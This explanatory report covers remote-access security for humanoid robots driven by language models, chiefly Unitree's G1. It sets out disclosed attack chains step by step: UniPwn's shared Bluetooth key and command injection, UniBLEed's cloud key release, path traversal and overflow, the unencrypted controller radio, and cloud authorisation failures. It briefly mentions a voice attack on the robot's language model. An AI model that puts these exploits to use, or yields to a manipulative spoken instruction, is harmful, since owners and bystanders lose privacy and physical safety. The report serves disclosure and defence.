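# Remote access to humanoid robots that run on language models: security and trust

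## How a language-model humanoid works and who can reach it

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, a trunk, two arms and, in most models, two legs. For decades engineers programmed these robots one movement at a time or steered them with a joystick. Many current models also take instructions in ordinary speech, which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) turns into tasks for the robot's other software. These robots connect over a network to their manufacturer, to a phone app and sometimes to a person who steers them remotely. Someone other than the owner might be able to use any of these connections to watch through the robot or move it.

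Outside researchers know most about the inside of one machine, the G1, which the Hangzhou company Unitree sells from $13,500.

### From a spoken request to a moving hand

A humanoid robot's control stack is the set of software layers between a request and the motors. When someone says "bring me the cup", microphones at the top of the stack pick up the sound and a speech recogniser turns it into text. A language model receives the text with a description of what the robot can do, and returns a plan: find the cup, walk to it, grasp it, walk back, hold it out.

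The language model is the step that most often needs the internet, since the largest models require far more computing power than a battery-powered robot carries. The G1, for example, uses ChatGPT to interpret voice commands and translate them into actions, according to researchers from the Chinese security firm Darknavy, whose December 2025 conference talk is covered in heise online's *39C3*.

Makers turn a plan in words into movement in two ways. The older is a library of fixed skills, such as "walk to this point" or "close the hand", which the plan calls by name. The newer is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In principle, it can handle a cup it has never seen, on a table nobody programmed it for. The Chinese maker Galbot has built its own models of this kind for factory work, according to Counterpoint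 Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and developers have begun to combine such models with "world models" that predict what will happen next in the scene.

A model that interprets camera images can run on the robot, on a computer in the same building or in a distant data centre. Where it runs determines who receives the images. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a guide from CIIRC, the Czech Technical University's robotics institute, cites a study that compared cloud and local processing on a G1. The study favoured local processing, partly because the cloud version sends raw video and sound off the premises.

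Balance and motor control are the lowest layer of the stack and have to run on the robot. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) give the fast control loops a deadline of 1 to 10 milliseconds in *SoK*, a survey of research on humanoid security. A round trip over the internet would often take longer. They cite an experiment on the ROBOTIS OP3, a small research humanoid whose balance loop ran a thousand times a second. Interference lasting millionths of a second made the loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over.

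A humanoid that loses its connection can usually still stand and walk, though it may no longer be able to interpret a request for a cup. Learning, telemetry (the data a robot automatically sends its maker) and software updates also go through the cloud, but none of them has to happen in the time the robot takes to make a single step.

### Inside the Unitree G1

The G1 stands 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. Unitree lists a depth camera, a 3D lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), four microphones, a speaker, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and a battery that lasts about two hours. The basic version has no jointed hands, so it could walk to the cup but would struggle to pick it up. The EDU version, for laboratories and developers, can have three-fingered hands.

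Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and mapped its software. The main board, behind the chest plate, has an eight-core Rockchip processor and runs a version of Linux adapted for tasks with strict timing. One master program starts and supervises the other services, of which 22 launch with the robot, three are for testing and one stays disabled. Network set-up and the update service start first, before anything that moves the legs.

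The motion controller used the most processing power, almost one and a half cores. The program that estimates the robot's posture and movement from its sensors used about a third of a core. The voice service ran continuously and used little processing power but over a gigabyte of memory.

These programs exchange messages through middleware, the software that connects the parts of a robot. The G1 uses DDS, a standard for fast publish-and-subscribe messaging, and works with ROS 2, a toolkit that many robotics laboratories use. The ROS 2 release it works with went out of support in May 2023. Unitree's *System architecture diagram* describes two computers on the EDU version. One runs the company's motion program and is closed to customers, and the other is for the buyer's own code.

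That code does not need to include instructions for walking. *Unitree G1*, an article on a robotics wiki, explains that a developer's program sends DDS messages to the built-in motion service, which does the balancing. This makes it easier for a student to try a new idea, but it would help an intruder just as much, because anyone who can send the right high-level message can make the robot walk.

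Five links connect the G1 to people and machines outside it. Unitree itself describes the Bluetooth, app and cloud links, heise online reports on the handheld controller, and Mayoral-Vilches observed the chat connection on a running robot.

| Link | Other end | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld radio controller | Whoever holds it | Movement commands |
| Bluetooth | Phone app within range | Network set-up and a security check |
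| WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video | Phone app, directly or through a relay server | Sound, video, lidar data and motion state out; control instructions in |
| MQTT, a lightweight messaging standard | Maker's cloud | Fault reports out; updates in; messages that set up the app's WebRTC link |
| Chat connection | A conversation server | Dialogue with the user |

A separate web service links each robot to its owner's account. Unitree states that the G1 connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it, that the operating data it collects includes no private information, and that the relay server neither collects nor analyses the video it forwards. Mayoral-Vilches disputes the first two claims. He recorded persistent connections that sent data about the robot to outside servers without explicit consent.

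### Who can reach the robot

Several parties have access because the product could not work as sold without them:

- The owner has the app, the handheld controller and, on an EDU model, the second computer.
- The maker receives fault reports and can install new software. It also runs the servers that introduce the app to the robot.
- A remote operator, where the maker or an employer offers teleoperation, sees through the cameras and steers the body, usually with a headset or hand controllers.
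- The model provider receives what people say to the robot, and sometimes images, and returns the text on which the robot acts.
- The cloud host owns the data centres where the maker's servers run. What it can read depends on how well the maker encrypts the traffic.

A model provider has no direct control over the G1's camera, but a change to its model could alter how thousands of robots respond to the same request. Governments can gain access indirectly, by ordering a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data or cooperate in other ways.

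Other people get in through flaws. Someone within radio range may exploit the Bluetooth set-up. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes a fault there that gives root access, meaning full administrative control. Darknavy's team took over a G1 through the radio link of its handheld controller. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network can try the robot's local services, and one who breaks into the maker's cloud can do whatever the cloud is permitted to do. A stranger can also talk to the robot and try to pass off a harmful instruction as legitimate. A person alone with the machine can open the chest and plug into the board.

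Remote monitoring means receiving a robot's video, sound, location or state from elsewhere. Remote control means making it move, speak or change its software. The US government cited both as risks when it barred imports of new foreign-made humanoids in 2026. According to the determination behind the ban, which Liu quotes in *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, outsiders could use the robots' data to surveil Americans and could "remotely commandeer the robots".

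Evidence that a robot sends out data is weak evidence that someone can control it remotely. A recording of fault reports leaving a G1 proves that data flows to a server, but not that anyone there can steer the robot. However, the link that brings live video to the app also carries control instructions back, and the link that uploads fault reports also delivers updates. Authorisation, the software's check on what each user may do, determines whether someone on such a link can only watch or can also drive the robot. If that check fails, an intruder can use the same link to take control. Updates are the broadest form of control because new software can change everything the robot does afterwards, though few owners would think of them that way.

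The number of robots an attacker can reach matters as much as the kind of access. A radio attack from the pavement affects the machines in one building, while a flaw in the maker's cloud could affect every connected robot worldwide at the same time. Compromising one robot can also expose others. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that several G1s shared one encryption key, so a secret recovered from one robot worked on the others. A flaw can also be wormable, meaning that each compromised robot can compromise the next without human help.

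### Why a body changes the risk

Someone who breaks into a home camera sees one room from one angle, and someone who breaks into a laptop can read files and listen. Breaking into a humanoid gives an intruder a camera and microphones on a machine that can walk to a better view. CIIRC notes that even joint positions and movement logs, collected over weeks, reveal the layout of a building and the routines of the people in it.

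The G1 can also hurt someone. It weighs 35 kilograms, so it is dangerous if it falls on a toddler or down a staircase. It is small and far weaker than a factory robot, and the basic version's arm carries only about two kilograms, but Unitree calls the machine "extremely powerful" and tells users to keep a safe distance. The Darknavy researchers altered the motion software and made a G1 throw punches at a test dummy in response to a spoken codeword.

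A legged robot that loses power may collapse on whoever is next to it, so cutting the power, the standard response to a hacked laptop, is risky here. Attacks also have to be detected quickly. Surve and colleagues point out that a walking robot can fall in the few seconds that an office network can tolerate before an alarm goes off.

Unlike a server in a locked room, a humanoid works in corridors and shops where anyone can walk up to it, and people respond to it socially. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pepper, a social robot on wheels, followed people into secure areas and persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device.

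The same survey, published in August 2025, proposes a seven-layer model of humanoid security that resembles the control stack. From the bottom up, the layers are:

1. Physical: motors, frame, power and circuit boards.
2. Sensing and perception.
3. Data processing, including the fast control loops.
4. Middleware.
5. Decision-making.
6. Application: task scripts, programming interfaces and updates.
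7. Social interface: speech, gesture and the trust people place in the machine.

The review covers 89 papers, selected from 530, and sorts 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences into these layers. Its main argument is that a problem in one layer can spread to others. For example, someone who rewrites low-level firmware through a debugging port can bias the robot's estimate of its own posture, and that error then misleads the planner without any further break-in.

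They also turn the model into a score. Each attack *i* gets a likelihood λ and an impact ι, both between 0 and 1, and its severity is the product:

ω<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> × ι<sub>i</sub>

An attack's severity is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. An attack that puts people or property at risk has an impact of 0.8, so if its likelihood were 0.5, its severity would be 0.4. The method then gives a zero to any attack that does not apply to the robot, gives credit for the robot's defences, and combines the results into a percentage. Pepper, the G1 EDU and the American warehouse robot Digit scored between 39.9% and 79.5%.

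Those decimals are somewhat doubtful, because the likelihoods rest partly on expert judgement and many of the 39 attacks come from experiments on drones, car sensors and industrial arms, which the authors apply to humanoids by analogy. They state that no major, publicly documented attack had hit a humanoid by the time they wrote. Mayoral-Vilches's central objection is that a field with so few real cases has little to systematise, and that hands-on work finds faults that no diagram predicts. The G1's Bluetooth fault supports his argument, since it comes from an ordinary failure to check what the user types. The layers are still a good list of places to look for faults, but there is much less evidence for the score as a measure of how likely an attack is.

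### How many humanoids there are

The size of the fleet limits how many robots a single flaw could reach, and published counts disagree. The highest count is over 50,000 Unitree G1s sold by the end of 2025, a figure heise online attributes to the Darknavy researchers.

Unitree's share prospectus contradicts the remark made in the conference talk. The company sold 5,632 humanoids of all models from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Even including its 33,294 four-legged robots, it sold fewer than 39,000 robots in those years. A prospectus carries legal penalties for false figures, so it deserves more weight than the talk. Adding Counterpoint's estimates for the first nine months of 2026 brings Unitree's humanoid total to roughly 17,000.

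The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations, and Robotics & Automation News (2026) lists the makers' shares. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts shipments above 18,000. The totals probably differ in part because some counts include robots with arms on a wheeled base, which Unitree's own figures leave out.

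Unitree's own figures provide a check on the lower two estimates. The company says it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025 (Shen, 2026, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*). Omdia had credited it with 4,200, and the 27% share Counterpoint gave it comes to about 4,300. Using 5,500 instead raises Omdia's total to about 14,300 and Counterpoint's to about 17,200, so the often-repeated figure of 15,000 is plausible and perhaps a little low.

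The 2026 counts come mainly from Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global.

| Period | Count by | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
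| 2025 | Omdia, via TechNode | about 13,000 | 39% | 32% | 8% |
| 2025 | Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | 31% | 27% | just over 5% |
| 2025 | IDC | over 18,000 | – | – | – |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 43% | 31% | 4.4% |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global, via WAM | 19,100 | 44% | 31% | – |
| July–September 2026 | Counterpoint, via ITHome | over 16,000 | 28.8% | 26.1% | 19.8% |

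A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Two research firms' estimates are well below that and within about 15% of each other, so their range is safer to use. Counterpoint's count for the year passed 38,000 in September.

IDC found that more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Few of these machines do housework. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 came mostly from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and reception areas. ITHome reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year.

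## Taking over a robot from nearby

A humanoid that greets visitors in a shop or theme park works within radio range of strangers. Three of its connections accept messages from nearby devices: the Bluetooth link used to set up Wi-Fi, the handheld controller's radio, and the local network. Researchers have taken over Unitree robots through each of the three.

### Why robots accept Bluetooth messages during set-up

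A new robot needs a Wi-Fi network's name and password to join it, and Unitree's G1 has no keyboard for typing them. Like many other makers, Unitree has the owner type them into a phone app, which sends them to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio that uses little power.

This channel is hard to secure because it has to work before the robot has any record of its owner. It also has to work again later, when someone replaces the router. A safe design needs at least four things:

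- Each robot has its own secret key, so that taking one machine apart gives no access to the others.
- The sender proves a right to configure this particular robot, for instance by pressing a button on its body or using the account that registered it.
- The robot treats the network name and password purely as text, rejects entries that are too long, and never runs them as instructions.
- The program that handles the messages has few privileges, so that a mistake in it does not give away the whole machine.

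Ordinary Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a shared key, can keep eavesdroppers out. It is not enough to prevent a takeover, because a stranger's phone can often pair as easily as the owner's.

### UniPwn, September 2025

Unitree's set-up channel lacked all four safeguards in 2025. Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found the faults, and UniPwn, the attack that uses them, became public on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

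The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a message with the robot's Bluetooth key. Every unit used the same key, and Makris had posted it online in July.
2. The robot decrypts the message and looks for a fixed word, which is also the same on every unit. If the word is there, the robot accepts the sender as a logged-in user.
3. The attacker sends a computer instruction in place of a Wi-Fi name or password. The robot passes it unchecked to a set-up script with root access, which carries it out.

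The researchers' published example only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead plant a hidden program that starts when the robot does, copies data out and blocks new firmware. The owner could not then rely on a later update to remove the program.

The flaws have several entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. The hacker group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) wrote one of them, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), and estimated the severity at 7.3 out of 10, which looks too low. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a user's login, which the group itself calls somewhat misleading. It also assumes no effect on the robot's availability, although the published example reboots the robot. With both assumptions corrected, the standard formula gives 8.8.

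UniPwn works on two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and the B2. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.4.4 for the humanoids and 1.1.8 for the four-legged robots. The same fault affects all four models because their firmware comes from a single codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

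The researchers first wrote to Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and it stopped answering that month. Makris already had bad experiences with Unitree over a backdoor he found in an older robot dog, the Go1, and the team decided to publish without a fix. He also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no reply.

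Unitree responded on LinkedIn on 29 September, saying it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates still had not fixed the vulnerability. Unitree could have finished the fixes without yet releasing them, but owners remained exposed for weeks after the instructions became public. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to switch off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that they would have to hack a Unitree robot first to truly secure it.

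### UniBLEed, August 2026

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, spent about three months on the G1 in 2026 and found two new ways to get root access. He published them on 27 August under the name UniBLEed, a pun on the abbreviation for Bluetooth Low Energy. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), the flaws affect the EDU version with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and he reproduced them on four robots. Nobody has confirmed the attack on other Unitree models, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), but some headlines describe it as working on every G1.

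#### Through the chatbot's file upload

The G1's chatbot accepts uploaded files as background knowledge. The upload service barely checked file names, so an attacker could choose a name that saved the file outside its intended folder. One folder an attacker could write to belonged to a service that runs scripts with root access, so a file saved there could run with full control of the robot.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* rates CVE-2026-76639 at 8.7 out of 10 for severity and lists two weaknesses that made it easier to exploit. A gateway on the robot passed messages from the local network to the middleware without requiring a login, and an encryption key sat in a file that any program on the robot could read.

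The attacker has to be on the robot's network, by Wi-Fi or cable. The attack does not involve the language model, so the attacker does not have to persuade it to do anything, unlike in the voice attack on the G1 that Darknavy's team demonstrated in 2025. A convenience feature introduced the fault, which is of a kind long known in web servers.

#### From Bluetooth through Unitree's cloud

CVE-2026-76640 starts from Bluetooth range and needs no cable or Wi-Fi password. The attack is longer than UniPwn:

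1. The attacker's device asks the robot for the material needed to log in. The robot replies without pairing, but it encrypts the reply so that only Unitree's servers can open it.
2. The attacker forwards the reply to Unitree's cloud from an ordinary free account. The cloud opened it and returned the robot's key, without checking whether the account owned that robot.
3. With the key, the attacker logs in to the Bluetooth set-up and makes the robot join a Wi-Fi hotspot under the attacker's control.
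4. Over that hotspot, the attacker uses the file-upload flaw to find out where the Bluetooth program sits in the robot's memory.
5. The attacker sends more set-up data than the program has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and makes the program run a command with root access.

The encryption in the first step was sound. Unitree appears to have relied on the cloud's private key as the security boundary, according to Laflamme's report, which Paganini (2026) quotes at length in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. But the cloud decrypted the package for any logged-in customer who asked, because Unitree checked the customer's login (authentication) and not whose robot it was (authorisation).

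The released key also unlocked the messages that set up the app's live audio and video link, so it was useful to a thief even before the last two steps. Laflamme writes that an intruder with root access could spy through the cameras and microphones, make the robot speak, replace its onboard AI models or switch off collision detection.

#### What Unitree fixed

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud between 1 July and 6 August 2026, at least three weeks before Laflamme published. On 6 August it paid him $5,000, of which $4,000 was for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the file upload. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives his bounties as $6,700, a total that may include other findings.

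The cloud repair protected every robot at once, and owners didn't have to install anything. But someone with an account bound to the target robot, such as a former employee whose access nobody removed, could still obtain its key and use the rest of the chain. Keys collected before July also still worked. The repair didn't change the file upload, which never depended on the cloud.

Closing the rest requires new firmware, and there is little evidence on whether a working fix is available. On 28 August The Hacker News could not identify any version that fixed either flaw. Xakep reported on 2 September that Unitree had patches for most of the problems but had not said whether they were in public releases. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported Laflamme's statement that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the chain. He has not checked the fix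 himself.

Based on Unitree's statement, the September firmware probably blocks the Bluetooth attack chain. The attack needs all five of its steps to work, so a report that it now fails does not show that Unitree also fixed the file upload. Owners with version 1.5.2 or earlier should assume that both flaws are present.

### What changed in a year

| | UniPwn (2025) | UniBLEed (2026) |
|---|---|---|
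| Bluetooth key | One for all units | One per robot, released by Unitree's cloud |
| Login | A fixed word | The robot's own key |
| Check on ownership | None | None until July 2026 |
| Handling of Wi-Fi details | Ran them as instructions, with root access | Overlong data led to root access |
| Confirmed models | G1, H1, Go2, B2 | G1 EDU |
| State at publication | No fix available | Cloud repaired, firmware fix unconfirmed |
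| Payment to researchers | None reported | $5,000 |

Unitree clearly improved the key and the login. In 2025 an attacker needed one published key and one message, but in 2026 Laflamme had to combine steps involving Bluetooth, the cloud, the phone app and the firmware, and get past a memory protection.

The program that receives the Wi-Fi details had improved much less. A year after UniPwn, it still mishandled them, and it still ran with enough privilege for an attacker who exploited it to control the whole robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, which would also describe UniPwn.

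INCIBE's list for UniPwn ends at G1 firmware 1.4.4 and the UniBLEed range begins at 1.4.5, so Unitree may have rebuilt the set-up channel between the two. But 1.4.4 may simply have been the newest release when the researchers tested.

Unitree's treatment of researchers changed most. According to the Darknavy team, the company only began to build a dedicated security team in 2025 and opened a response centre for vulnerability reports on 19 November that year. Laflamme wrote to Unitree that October about a flaw in the Go2 robot dog and received an answer the next day. In his account of the case, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) calls the staff prompt and respectful but badly overstretched.

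Laflamme gave only Unitree a private link to his technical report, but within days a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Laflamme believes this was an honest mistake. Unitree's account of the leak is not public. Such leaks are a serious matter for anyone who reports a flaw, because attackers can use the report as instructions if it gets out before the flaw is fixed.

Laflamme later described the UniBLEed collaboration as close to ideal. Unitree paid him, so his praise alone would be weak evidence, but the dates support it. In 2025, four months of messages produced no fix before publication, while in 2026 the most important fix took about two months.

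### The controller, the local network and an American robot dog

#### A radio remote that software cannot repair

Darknavy's team found that the radio link between the G1 and its handheld controller has no encryption and almost no authentication. The robot identifies its controller by a two-byte value, so a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities. heise online reported that in a recorded demonstration, the team drove a G1 without ever having touched it or known its pairing password. The abstract of the CCC talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes this as an attack by someone nearby, over short-range radio.

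This flaw gives an intruder less access than UniBLEed does. It lets them move the robot but does not by itself give them the camera feed or root access. However, it will last longer. Unitree told the researchers that only the next generation of hardware can close it, so G1s already in use will have an exposed remote for as long as they work, even if their owners install every update and isolate the Wi-Fi.

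#### Open middleware on the Go2

Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found a flaw in the Go2's internal messaging, which Laflamme reported in October 2025. The Go2 uses DDS, the same middleware standard as the G1. Affected versions did not check who sent certain messages, so anyone on the robot's network could send it a small program. The robot saved the program and assigned it to a button on the handheld controller, and the assignment survived a restart. The next time the operator pressed that button, the program ran with root access.

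GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) records this flaw as CVE-2026-27509, with a severity score of 8.5. The attack needs an unwitting operator, so it does not spread on its own. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted only proof-of-concept use.

Ordinary Go2 owners were better protected than laboratories. Laflamme's attack already failed on the consumer version of firmware 1.1.11, where Unitree had hidden the relevant messages. He then found another way in through the phone app, and Unitree patched that route in February 2026. The original hole will probably stay open on the EDU version because of what Laflamme calls the nature and requirements of that product. Developers buy an EDU robot to send it their own messages. Unitree could require a login for those messages and still let developers send them, but customers would then have to change the programs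 they have already written. An EDU robot's security therefore depends on the network it is on, and university networks have many users.

#### The Vision 60

Almost all of these findings concern one maker, Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are cheap and easy to get. A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its rivals are safer, and a more expensive American machine has similar faults.

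The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, an American company that supplies US special forces, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. It is not a humanoid, but its operators also steer it from a tablet over a wireless link. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that this link has neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could record the traffic between tablet and robot, imitate the tablet and take full control. INCIBE rated this critical, at 9.2. The link can also run over the mobile phone network, so the attacker does not always have to be nearby.

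Nine months later a second advisory followed, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), about version 5.5.0 of the control app. It covers three flaws:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. The severity is 8.7.
- Someone with a modified app could join a session in progress and watch the video without the operator noticing. The severity is 7.7.
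- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from taking back control. The severity is 8.7.

The last of these attacks is arguably the worst in practice, because it makes the controller useless, and the controller is what a person will reach for when they see a robot misbehave.

Neither advisory reports a solution. Ghost Robotics may have repaired its customers' robots without announcing it, but there is no public evidence of that. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of the flaws.

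### How far an attack could spread

UniPwn and UniBLEed were both presented as wormable. *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, makes the strongest version of this claim, describing UniBLEed as passing from each G1 to the next in range "and so on indefinitely".

The evidence that a worm could spread between robots comes from one experiment. Laflamme used a compromised G1 to attack a second G1 in the same room, and the attack succeeded. This went further than the UniPwn team's published example, which only rebooted a robot. But with two robots, the experiment could test only one hop. A worm also needs the second robot to take over a third, which is fairly likely when all of them run the same software, but nobody has tried it.

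UniPwn was probably a better worm than UniBLEed, although nobody demonstrated it spreading. It needed only a radio and a key that every robot shared, so no one could have switched it off centrally. UniBLEed had to fetch a new key from Unitree's cloud for each victim, and when Unitree added the ownership check, the attack chain Laflamme had tested stopped working everywhere at once. The newsletter's claim of "indefinitely" was therefore already out of date when it was published on 4 September.

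A rough calculation gives an idea of what spread would require. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of new cases that each case causes. For robots it can be written as:

R = n × u × s

A compromised robot compromises *n* × *u* × *s* others on average, where *n* is the number of other robots within range, *u* is the share of them without the patch, and *s* is the chance that an attack on an unpatched robot succeeds. The attack grows if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

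| Illustrative case | n | u | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall with 12 other robots, most unpatched | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Same hall, 10% unpatched | 12 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Same hall, most unpatched, unreliable attack | 12 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Home with one other robot | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the hall, with an attack that works half the time, R falls to 1 when one robot in six is unpatched. Owners would therefore have to update more than 83% of the robots to stop an outbreak from growing. If 10% were unpatched, a chain of infections would reach fewer than 2.5 robots on average, including the first.

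None of these inputs was measured. The formula also assumes that every robot has the same number of neighbours, that each attack succeeds or fails independently, that the robots stay switched on and that nobody intervenes. It also assumes that each newly compromised robot has new neighbours to attack, so an R of 3.6 gives 13 more compromised robots in the second round and 47 in the third. That assumption is false inside a single hall, where about seven of the 12 neighbours are vulnerable and the outbreak would stop at roughly eight robots unless one of them went somewhere else.

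The success rate, *s*, is the least certain number. If Laflamme's test between robots worked at the first attempt, that one success is consistent with a wide range of rates, even one as low as 5%. He also reproduced the flaws on four machines, which is encouraging for an attacker, but a researcher at a desk can retry and adjust, while an unattended robot can only do what the attacker programmed. Since July, *s* should be close to zero for a stranger without a stolen key. A fleet registered to a single account might be an exception, because whoever steals that account could request the key of every robot in the fleet.

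The number of vulnerable robots nearby depends on which kinds share the flaw and where they are kept. Besides its humanoids, Unitree sold 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to company filings cited by Reuters. UniPwn worked on both kinds, so among that year's sales it had over four times as many potential targets as a flaw limited to humanoids would have. Few homes have a humanoid, but a show or laboratory may have a dozen in one room.

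A hijacked robot that can walk may also spread the attack to other robots. AHA! describes a hypothetical attacker who hijacks a police robot during a hostage situation and walks it back towards the other robots. A short-range attack could cross the gap between two buildings this way. Unlike a takeover through the maker's cloud, it would be slow, conspicuous and limited by the robot's battery, and anyone who saw the robot leave could go after it.

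## Taking over many robots through the maker's cloud

A Bluetooth worm can spread only to robots within a few metres of one it has infected. The maker's cloud, the servers through which robots, apps and the maker exchange messages, is connected to every robot that is online, so a mistake there can expose a whole fleet to someone in another country. Between March 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported mistakes of this kind at five companies. Only one case involves a humanoid, Unitree's G1. The others involve a robot dog, vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and a talking desktop toy.

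### How an app reaches a robot from far away

Home routers normally block connections that start outside, so someone at work who wants to see through their robot's camera at home cannot connect to it directly. The robot contacts the maker's servers when it switches on and keeps that connection open. The phone app contacts the same servers, which pass messages between the two. The Verge, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), points out that people expect these apps to work away from home. Unless they have built a tunnel into their own network, their data has to go through the cloud.

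Many makers use the MQTT messaging standard to communicate with their robots. A program called a broker sorts messages into named channels, or topics, and each robot has its own topics, usually with its serial number in the name. Anyone who subscribes to a robot's topics receives what it reports, and anyone who can publish to its command topic can send it commands.

The broker therefore needs both authentication, by a password, token or digital certificate, and authorisation. For authorisation, it has to check that the user owns the robot, or that the owner has shared it with them, before passing on a message.

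Developers can easily leave out the ownership check without noticing, because the official app requests only the user's own robot and works without the check. The fault appears when someone writes a program that requests a different serial number, or every topic at once.

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a French software engineer, accidentally gained control of other people's robot vacuums through the maker's cloud. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. When he logged in with the token meant to prove he owned one vacuum, the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000, in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). DroneXL (2026) attributes this to DJI's message broker, which checked logins but had no access controls on individual topics.

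Azdoufal could watch live video, listen through the microphones and see floor plans. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes a test on a Verge journalist's robot. Using only the robot's serial number, Azdoufal could tell from another country that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate map of the house. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI had not fully fixed the vulnerability when the story came out.

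An ownership check depends on an accurate record of who owns each robot. If a serial number is enough to register a robot, a stranger who has seen the box can register it too. Pressing a button on the robot's body, as in a safe Bluetooth set-up, is better proof of ownership. The maker also has to remove the old owner from the record when a robot is sold, and should be able to let a family member use the camera without letting them install software.

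### The tunnel in the Go1 robot dog, March 2025

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later found UniPwn, discovered a remote-access program called CloudSail on their own Go1s, the robot dogs that Unitree released in 2021. CloudSail came from the Chinese company Zhexi, and engineers normally use it to manage industrial equipment behind a firewall. On the Go1, it started when the robot was turned on and opened a tunnel to the outside once the robot was online. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) reports that Unitree's documentation did not mention the program and that owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

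A single management key worked for every dog on the service, and the researchers recovered it. According to CyberInsider, they could use it to see all connected robots and their internet addresses, open a tunnel to any of them, and watch through the cameras without a login. If an owner had not changed the factory password, they could also take full control of that owner's dog and use it to reach other machines on the same network.

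SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the researchers counted 1,919 dogs that had connected, but only two were still active. The design had exposed nearly 2,000 robots over several years. Most connections came from Chinese addresses, and others came from MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. The pair confirmed the flaw on each other's dogs, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), so the two active robots may have been their own.

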